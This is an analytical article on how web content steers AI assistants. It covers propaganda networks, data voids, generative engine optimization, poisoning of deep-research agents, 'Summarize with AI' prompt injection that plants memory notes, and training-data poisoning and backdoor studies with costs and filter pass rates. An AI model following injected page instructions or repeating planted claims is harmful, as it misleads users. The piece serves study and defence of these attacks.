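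The main disagreement is over how often chatbots repeat the claims. Malign prompts made up a third of NewsGuard's test, enough to produce almost all of its 33% headline figure if every one had succeeded, but chatbots also repeated false claims in response to other prompts. Asked the leading question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten repeated the false story that he had. Four said yes when NewsGuard simply asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published only overall percentages and examples, so it's impossible to tell what an ordinary user would have seen. The scoring widens the gap further, since an answer that repeated a story with a caution counted against the chatbot in NewsGuard's audit but might not have in the other.

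A chatbot given a malign prompt may also write a false story simply because it was asked to, without drawing on planted content. About 151 of NewsGuard's answers repeated a false story, and at most 56 of those linked to Pravda. The network may have influenced the other 95 or more, but they could equally come from Russian state media, social networks or the wording of the question. In the later audit, Gemini repeated false claims most often, at 13.5%, while almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, so citing the network and repeating false claims seem to be different failures.

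Neither audit compared the chatbots' answers with those given without the Pravda sites on the web. Both measured how chatbots handle false stories that the network also carries, so they do not show how much the network itself changes the answers.

### If data voids are the cause, does flooding still pay?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in response to all kinds of prompts. The links appeared only for narrow prompts, so the paper attributes them to data voids and treats foreign manipulation as the smaller problem.

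The evidence for voids is good, but it doesn't show that flooding fails. Copied Telegram posts are unlikely to displace the thousands of reliable pages about the war in Ukraine, but a search about an invented incident may return only pages that repeat the invention. VIGINUM saw this in Google in 2023, before assistants with web search were common. Its test site did not appear among the first results for "France Ukraine", but it came top for "leader palestine syndicate", a rare query tied to current events. The operators of a network that copies everything don't need to predict the next void, because the network already has pages on thousands of obscure subjects. A new false story also creates its own void, which lasts until somebody debunks the story.

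The audit argues in reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche topics, which Pravda does not do. But when software produces articles at almost no cost, such a campaign has little reason to be selective.

How much the sponsor gains depends on how many people ask about the planted stories, which neither audit measured. In a hypothetical example, if one question in 10,000 touched on a Pravda story and 5% of the answers to those questions repeated it, one answer in 200,000 would be affected. That could still be worth the price of running a copying program, though it would make no difference to almost all users.

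The two explanations favour different remedies. If the problem is a known set of sites, developers can block them, but NewsGuard objects that the network keeps adding domains and that its claims are also available from the outlets it copies. The data-void explanation favours warnings on thinly covered questions, which search engines already show inconsistently and could pass on to assistants, and arrangements with news organizations to fill gaps before someone else does. Such arrangements can work for recurring falsehoods, such as the stories about biological laboratories, but news organizations cannot correct a story before it is invented. For new stories, an assistant has to recognize that its sources are few and tell the user.

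Blocking known propaganda sites is still worthwhile. In the later audit, 30 answers linked to Pravda without using the link to support a false claim. Only one of them described the site as a source of disinformation, and a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Removing the site from the results would have prevented this, whatever caused the void.

### The case that the alarm is overdone

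A chatbot will present a Pravda story as fact only if a user asks a very specific question on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* considers this combination rare in normal use. It also warns that alarm can do harm. The people running Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and frightening Western reports help them do so. Panic about disinformation can reduce trust in reliable media as well as bad media and increase support for repressive policies. It may also distract from more common abuses of AI, such as writing phishing messages.

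This criticism of NewsGuard's headline claims is fair. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated" in the outputs of Western AI systems, but the chatbots in its audit cited 92 different Pravda articles. It also said it had "confirmed" that the network was deliberately infiltrating chatbots, but an audit of answers cannot confirm that. The American Sunlight Project had written more carefully that the network "may have been" built to do this.

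The reassuring result also has limits. It comes from four chatbots tested with English prompts on a single day, and the researchers call it preliminary. It mainly concerns retrieval. Some Pravda text is now in Common Crawl, and links in answers cannot show whether it affects models through training.

### Links on Wikipedia and X

Pravda pages could also reach AI systems through sites that developers trust more. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. VIGINUM had already found one user adding two Pravda articles to a French Wikipedia page about the Red Sea the day after it was created.

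The links are less worrying than their total suggests. Russian and Ukrainian pages hold 79% of them, and English pages hold 133, or 7%. Most lead to crimea-news, one of the older sites, and many support biographies and chronologies of local events. Some editors may just have needed a source for a regional appointment. On the Ukrainian Wikipedia, the affected articles include accounts of Russian military losses, which Kremlin propagandists would have little reason to publicize. DFRLab interprets the timing and the overlaps between languages as signs of coordination, but the links alone aren't enough to distinguish a coordinated campaign from careless sourcing. A link also contaminates training data less than a false sentence does, because a model trained on the article learns mainly from its text.

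Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts, provide even weaker evidence of contamination. The researchers found 153 notes that mentioned Pravda sites between late 2023 and early 2025. About 110 gave evidence against a claim, and most cited the network to debunk it. A program that only counts links would record such notes as successes for Pravda.

In the same study, none of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini warned the user about the network when asked for content from it. The test was simple and the requests were direct, so it mainly shows that, in early 2025, the assistants weren't using information about the network that was already public.

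### Partisan news sites in the US midterms

NewsGuard ran a similar audit before the American midterm elections of November 2026, this time on "pink slime", partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from a Politico Magazine article by two NewsGuard analysts, published on 25 September. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the sites were the only sources cited in the text.

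ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 71% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so smaller differences between chatbots mean little. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but NewsGuard notes that the left-leaning sites publish far more.

As in 2025, the result depends on the choice of questions. The analysts based them on what the partisan sites had covered, so the 48% rate applies to questions on which such a page was known to exist, not to questions about the midterms in general. Local politics is full of data voids, and for some of these questions there may have been little else to cite. The audit also counted citations, not false statements, and a partisan site can report a candidate's position correctly. The audit does not show that anyone wrote the pages for AI, and the sites' owners may have had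 only human voters in mind. It does show that an assistant can pass on a campaign's message without its label, and a sponsor who reads the results now has a reason to try to make that happen.

### Israeli-funded websites written for chatbots

Israel's campaign included paying to affect how chatbots present certain subjects, an aim stated in a contract. American law requires people who work to influence US opinion for a foreign government to register with the U.S. Department of Justice and file their agreements. One such company is Clock Tower X, run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. Its original $6 million contract, as Responsible Statecraft reported, promises websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

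Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Parscale confirmed the aim to reporters and described it as correcting false claims. The company set up at least 11 sites with names such as Justorium and Allyvia. Each looks like the site of an independent organization but carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. The Justice Department's register lists more than thirty filings of published material from the company between late May and early August 2026. The operation is much more open than the Pravda network, although a person who reads only a chatbot's answer may never see the statement. Like the Pravda sites, most of these sites have few readers. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026) puts the typical audience at a few hundred visitors a month.

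The large sums that often lead reports about the campaign are a poor guide to what Israel spends on AI. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) gives the total as $46.5 million. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed $31.5 million for "Digital Advertising", at $4.5 million a month from April to October. The filing describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and does not mention AI. Under the original contract, at least 80% of the content was for young people on TikTok, Instagram and similar platforms.

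A second project targets chatbots more narrowly. In August 2026 the Hanover Institute, a new think tank with Israeli backing, published 124 reports in nine days about Gaza, genocide and antisemitism. Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026) describes how it used technology designed to get content cited by AI tools. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) puts the cost at $100,000. The reports are anonymous, and their titles resemble questions users might type into a chatbot, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?" Assistants favour pages that closely match the question, so the format makes sense. YAC News reports that US filings show payments to Piro Inc. to run the institute, and that AI wrote most of the reports.

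There is much less evidence that any of this works. The Washington Examiner's reporters tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the Clock Tower X sites and could not. YAC News says that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have since cited material from the campaign. Both reports may be right, since they come from different months and may concern different pages. Other coverage adds less evidence than its quantity suggests, because some of it shares sources. For example, Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* (2026) relies on documents that Politico had examined. Porath (2026), in *Israel’s flailing chatbot army*, presents the spending as a substitute for traditional lobbying that no longer works. No published test has compared assistants' answers to the same questions about Gaza with and without these pages among their sources. Such a test would be harder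 to score than the one with the invented wristband, because much of the dispute is about framing, and an answer can favour a sponsor's view without containing a false statement.

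## How can a few web pages change what an assistant says today?

An assistant that searches the web may answer from only a few pages, so anyone who writes some of them can change the answer without changing the model. The clearest evidence comes from invented subjects, like the Apollo-9 wristband.

### A narrow question finds few pages

Thomas Germain's hot-dog article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the "2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International". Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for this subject, so a single page could dominate it. Google's Gemini copied the article nearly word for word, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat its claim. Germain also found serious cases, in which AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects" and answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey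 came from the promoted companies' press releases.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how much existing coverage of a subject matters. They wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and one side of a familiar technology debate, and posted each on nine publishing platforms. The articles contained distinctive phrases and figures, called markers, so that the researchers could recognize their material in an answer. They questioned ten assistants every day for a week. Eight cited the articles about the invented concept, but only three cited those about the product, and only three cited those about the debate.

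| Subject | Answers citing the articles | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 36% | 5% |
| Technology debate | 19% | 4% |

These rates include only answers from the day an assistant first cited an article on the subject. Over the whole week, 17.5% of all answers cited one and 7.5% contained a marker. Both the product and the concept were invented, but the questions about the product asked what to buy, so assistants could recommend real products instead. That may explain why so few of the product's markers appeared in answers, though the test cannot separate this from other differences between the subjects. In a repeat with ten more invented subjects, 32% of answers cited the planted posts, and one subject never appeared.

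Questions about a private person can be just as narrow. The FBI says an Oregon man used poisoned AI Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims.

### A close match can beat a reliable source

Retrieval systems favour pages that closely match the question, but they also favour certain sites, which don't necessarily check what they publish. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten assistants and found that ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten sites each assistant cited most. They tried to open accounts on 22 such platforms and found it fairly easy to register and post on 15 of them. They also paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later ByteDance's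 assistant Doubao was citing one of them.

The choice of site made a large difference. For each of five little-known travel subjects, the researchers put one article on a platform that assistants often cite and a matching one on a platform that they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared in answers first. The best of the less-cited platforms needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. Germain succeeded with his own little-visited site, but there was no competing article in his case, while the WordPress posts competed with one on an often-cited platform.

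Once an assistant retrieves a page, the page's wording can affect how much of the answer comes from it. *GEO* (2023), the paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced generative engine optimization, measured this with a "position-adjusted word count". This is the share of an answer's words that a source accounts for, with more weight on words near the beginning. In tests on Perplexity, adding quotations to a page raised its score by 22%. Adding statistics or references raised it by up to 9% and a second measure, "subjective impression", by up to 37%. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered the word-count score from 24.1 to 21.9.

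People still repeat the claim that GEO increases visibility by 40%, but Martinez rejects it as a general rule because the figure is the largest relative gain on one measure in one configuration. The GEO paper showed that a page's presentation matters once the page has been retrieved, not that rewriting a page will help it reach more people.

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of wording on current assistants. The researchers published six product pages for each of 80 invented brands. The six products had the same specifications and almost the same price, but the researchers rewrote the descriptions and reviews on five of the pages, using a different GEO method for each. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked them to rank the products. The version rewritten with a method called CORE came first for 66% to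 76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance. No other rewrite came first for more than about 12%.

CORE had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it partly on ChatGPT's rankings. They also gave the pages directly to the assistants, so these figures don't measure whether a search would have found them. The method doesn't work on every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same texts without web access, ranked the CORE version last on average. An automated checker also flagged all 80 descriptions that had been rewritten to add statistics, one of the techniques from the 2023 paper, for numbers that the specifications contradicted or did not support.

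### Copies look like independent agreement

A model may treat a repeated claim as confirmed even when one person wrote all the pages. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes how the security company Lasso tested this with a gluten-free recipe website that falsely claimed colloidal silver could heal coeliac disease. When several fake editorial articles repeated the claim, the model Llama-4-Maverick promoted it in 92% of runs. Adding a listicle raised the rate to 98%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 84%. Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted the claim in the same tests, so models need not treat repetition as proof.

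Publishing more articles brings diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues posted between one and 20 articles about each of six invented subjects on Sohu, a Chinese portal. The ten assistants together cited the single article 24 times and the set of 20 articles 128 times, about five times as many citations for 20 times as many articles. Each subject had a different number of articles, so part of the difference in citations may come from the subjects. Still, the result is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that clients of Chinese GEO vendors did not appear in more answers when they published more.

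### One answer hides the disagreement

A list of search results shows who is making each claim and often who disputes it. An assistant combines its sources into a single text, and a reader may never learn that one of them contradicted the answer. The search consultant Lily Ray told the BBC, "Before, Google would give you 10 blue links" (quoted in Ticong, 2026, *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). Links under the answer help only readers who open them. Germain told Scientific American that few people do, and that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information.

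The summary can also leave out the signs that a source is joking. In June 2026, members of a Reddit group that discusses poisoning AI systems posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him, and that Vance had died at the age of 205. People who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead then read in its AI summary that he had died of rabies on 7 June. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) reported the error on 26 June.

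So much has been written about Trump that a shortage of pages cannot explain the mistake. Most news stories about a living president don't say that he is alive, so the hoax matched the question better. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group has 46,000 followers. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the group was "clearly satire". That is a reasonable judgement about people reading the forum, but users of the AI summary saw none of the absurd details.

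### Agents that search more, but reuse the same pages

Deep-research agents run many searches to answer one question, then write a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that different searches on a topic often lead to the same pages, some of which anyone can add to, so running many searches may not protect an agent from a single bad page.

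The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions formed 11 groups, on subjects such as antivirus software, cryptocurrency and cancelling a Comcast subscription. User-generated content, from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved. Reddit supplied more than half of that content. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions comparing products.

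They put the same questions to two commercial agents and could see the agents' citations but not their searches. User-generated content made up 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. Developers can therefore avoid heavy use of such pages, at least in what their agents cite.

Posting false recommendations on Reddit could have misled real people, so the researchers simulated the posts. Their software, GEOSTORM, intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and left the live pages unchanged. If the results included a targeted page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's search extract, which was typically about 25 words long. Otherwise, the agent received the normal results. In one run, a 12-word sentence about a fictitious restaurant near Austin was enough for Co-STORM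 to call the restaurant "highly recommended" and cite Reddit.

The table gives the results with one targeted page for each group of questions.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Cited it | Named the invented product or business | Named it, when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

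The "38–51%" in the paper's abstract comes from the last column, but the abstract wrongly describes it as the share of reports that cite the planted text. The fourth column is more relevant to users. It shows that between a fifth and just over a third of reports named something that doesn't exist.

Agents that read whole pages were only partly protected. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per group. The added text made up at most 4% of the text the agents received, but 18% to 31% of reports still named the invented product or business. Results also varied by subject. When an agent retrieved the altered search extract, it named a fictitious roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports and a fictitious cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved a targeted page.

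After an early draft became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks there. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM, using the same kind of simulation to promote a nonexistent compound. The agent received the planted text in 99 runs and named the compound in 46 reports (10% of the total). This lower figure is probably a better guide to what an attacker could achieve across a wide range of questions, because in the main test the researchers had chosen their target pages by observing which ones the agents retrieved for those same questions.

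Two other features of the study make its rates hard to apply to current products. The open-source agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that also did badly in Lasso's test. The study simulated posts but not moderators, who might delete real posts before a search engine finds them.

### Instructions that outlast the page

The planted text in these experiments works as false evidence. Other planted text contains instructions for the model, such as to recommend a certain company. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A model receives the user's request and the contents of web pages as text in the same context, so it may follow an instruction from a page as if the user had given it.

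In February 2026, Microsoft described a commercial version that uses buttons marked "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Because the request appears in the box where the user normally types, the assistant can easily mistake it for the user's own instructions.

Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including health and financial services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to store entire advertisements. Free software lets website owners add such a button easily, which probably helped the practice spread. These are counts of attempts, but success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the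 reported effects in its own assistant, Copilot.

An assistant's memory is a set of saved notes about the user that it can draw on in later conversations. If an attempt to plant a note succeeds, the note remains until the user finds and deletes it, even if the company takes down its whole website. Outsiders would also struggle to notice the problem, since an auditor who asks the same question from a new account gets an answer unaffected by the note.

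Planted facts can persist after the page that contained them is removed. A correction to a shared search index reaches every user at once, but each user has to separately remove a false fact saved in their assistant's memory.

### How quickly does an answer recover?

Public embarrassment can produce a quick correction. Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview had stopped naming Germain and now said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT at first invented a "hypothetical" ranking of other journalists. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's title, called it false and linked to his article. The answers had changed while the page was still online, perhaps because the companies intervened or because the many news stories about the hoax changed what the assistants found.

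Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police by their hula hoop skills. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI Overview presented the fictitious officers as real. If Google had already corrected the hot dog claim by then, it had fixed the famous claim but missed a similar one. DuckDuckGo's rabies error also appears to be gone, but neither case shows how long recovery took.

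Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring a lasting effect. They left their 27 articles online for 11 days, deleted them all, and asked the ten assistants the same questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept, and several other assistants cited them occasionally. The researchers suggest that stored copies or slow updates to search indexes were the cause.

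The assistants had stopped citing the articles about the technology debate by the first day after deletion. Perhaps answers recover faster when other pages can replace the deleted ones, though these articles had few citations to begin with. For the invented product, citations moved from Alibaba's Qwen to Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao after the deletion, so checking only one assistant could have wrongly suggested that the answers had recovered.

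Some assistants were still citing deleted pages when the experiment ended, so it shows only that recovery can take more than four days. This was also an easy case, because the researchers controlled every article and could delete them together. A commercial or political campaign may have copies of its articles on hundreds of accounts. Zhang and colleagues did not test how their results would change over time.

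No one appears to have published a measurement of how long answers take to recover fully after a page is removed or a developer blocks the site. A test would need to track how often assistants make the false claim before the page is published, while it is online and after it is removed, until the rate returns to its starting level. Counting citations would not be enough, because an assistant can keep repeating a claim after it stops linking to the source.

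## Can planted text get into a model's training data?

Training data is an attractive target because a model trained on a false page keeps what it learned after the page is gone. It is also a difficult target, because a crawler has to collect the text and the text has to pass several filters, and the person planting it controls neither the crawler nor the filters.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

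Early research on data poisoning, which means adding material to training data to change a model's behaviour, mostly assumed that an attacker could get the material in. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten popular image collections. The publishers of these collections distributed only lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to serve different images. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the largest collections. They bought a few domains, served no images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have altered.

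For text, the researchers studied Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and a false edit that is online when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Without making any edits, the researchers estimated from the public edit history that well-timed changes could reach 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more exposed than English.

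They searched two of the image collections for signs that anyone had already done this and found none. Six of the ten collections have since added digital fingerprints that reveal a changed image. Common Crawl is harder to protect this way because web pages constantly change for legitimate reasons, and no trusted original exists to compare them with.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, then showed that planted text making up 0.1% of the pretraining data could change how a finished chatbot behaved. But they put the text directly into the data, so their experiment did not test whether text planted on the web would get there. Evidence from Wikipedia cannot answer that question either, because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the training collection Dolma 3. Almost all the rest comes from ordinary web pages, which developers filter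 heavily.

### Following a comment through the filters

Graf and colleagues studied reader comments, which let outsiders add text to pages they do not own. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training collection:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

A page is "injectable" if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is "captured" if it remains after software converts the crawled page to plain text. The text is "not filtered" if the page then passes the developer's filters.

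For the first factor, the researchers took 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the stored copies with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3. They did not post anything on real websites. The planted text survived extraction on 71.9% of the pages.

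Three filters determine the last factor. The first applies simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses, and 28.8% of the pages passed it. The second keeps only pages recognizably in English, and 40.4% of the remaining pages passed. The third is a classifier that scores writing quality, and 47.1% of the pages that reached it scored high enough. Multiplying the three shares gives 5.5%. The table applies each step to a million crawled pages.

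| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall chance is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which does not match its own factors.)

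The filters rejected most pages whether or not they contained planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments, which passed 5.5% of the time. The researchers also had a language model reword the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters score the page as a whole, so a short comment under a well-written article will usually pass if the article does.

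### Is 190,000 pages a realistic estimate?

At 0.13%, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the final collection. (The number 250 comes from a separate experiment, described below.) Most of those pages have no comments, so they would post closer to 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could easily handle this.

The estimate overstates the attacker's chances for several reasons. A page that displays comments may no longer accept them, or may accept them only from registered users. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 surviving documents would require more than 800,000 pages. The simulation also had no moderators or spam filters, which would remove many automated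 comments. It began with pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it left out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears.

An attacker could also do better than the estimate, for example by choosing pages likely to pass the filters. The result comes from one developer's filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

Graf and colleagues' comparison of 0.13% of documents with Wikipedia's smaller share of Dolma 3 makes the threat look larger than it is. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, about 70 million in a crawl of two billion. Even then, each comment would add only a few dozen words, whereas a Wikipedia article is a whole document.

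Planted text can also enter training data as whole pages. The GEO vendors in China and the sites of the Pravda network publish their own pages, so they don't need to find one that accepts outside text. HALFLIFE gives no estimate for these pages, but they face similar filters, and whether they pass depends partly on language. A Chinese advertorial would fail the English filter in Dolma 3 but not the filters of a developer building a Chinese collection.

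### Why advertisements fail and plain claims survive

Buying advertisements can put text on thousands of websites, but it does not work as a way to plant text in training data. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found that 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. A website normally sends the visitor's browser a page with a gap in it, and a script then fetches the advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running the script, so the advertisement is missing from the saved copy.

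Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but the advertisements sat in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. Any text the slots added to the page itself was Google's own suggested links or stray computer code. The test excluded sponsored articles, which the publisher adds to the page as ordinary text and a crawler would save like any other article.

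Another obstacle is synthetic rewriting, in which a developer has a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. The researchers planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages and passages repeating the preceding question word for word survived in 1.0%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

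This is to be expected, because the rewriting model is supposed to keep a page's meaning and discard noise, and it treats a false claim as part of the meaning. In another test, harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but the unusual trigger word planted with them survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors, which depend on a trigger, but much less against a sentence saying that Orvelin lowers blood pressure.

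### What 250 documents did

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document had a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then a long run of gibberish.

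With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and to write normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the greater dilution. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, though further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

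None of these experiments changed a model's factual answers about the world, and the backdoors have no effect unless a user types the trigger. A backdoor may also be easier to plant than a false claim about a well-known subject, because the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data and no clean text contradicts the planted association. A false claim would have to outweigh the other text about its subject. Orvelin might be an intermediate case, since few other pages mention it, but the experiments did not test this.

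The result is often misquoted. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) appears under a summary saying that it takes "fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM". DFRLab writes that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large and highly capable models, but the largest model in the study was small by current standards, and only answers to prompts containing the trigger were affected. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes it as a study of simple backdoors and "low-stakes behaviors", and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

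The study also did not test whether its backdoors survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that some backdoors do. They tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoors were stronger in the larger ones. Separately, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found, in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, that a model's overall quality declines as the poisoned share of its training data grows.

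The figure of 190,000 pages is misleading because it combines HALFLIFE's 0.13% survival rate for one kind of text with the 250-document threshold for another. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 documents contain as much text as some 8,400 comments. The documents were also full of gibberish, which almost never survives rewriting. Anthropic says that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data, which its experiment did not test.

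### Can planted comments change a model's preferences?

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary claims separately. They wrote short texts favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, each giving a reason such as safety or comfort. For each pair of brands, they put 40 texts into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned each model on clean examples.

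They measured the effect by comparing the probability the model gave to a sentence favouring the planted brand with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the brands swapped. Models trained without planted text favoured the planted brand a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that share.

| Model size | Before tuning: 0.001% planted | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% planted | 0.01% | 0.1% |
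|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect is clear at every model size. At the lowest rate, it is also larger in the larger models, but that may be because they trained on more text, so the same percentage gave them more planted text, rather than because they are more easily influenced. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw roughly 270,000 planted tokens, and their preferences moved by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. This suggests that for preferences, as for backdoors, the amount of planted text may matter more than its share of the data. If so,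 larger training sets will not protect models just by diluting the planted text. However, each pair of brands had only 40 texts, so each text must have appeared roughly a hundred times in these runs, and a real campaign might be more varied.

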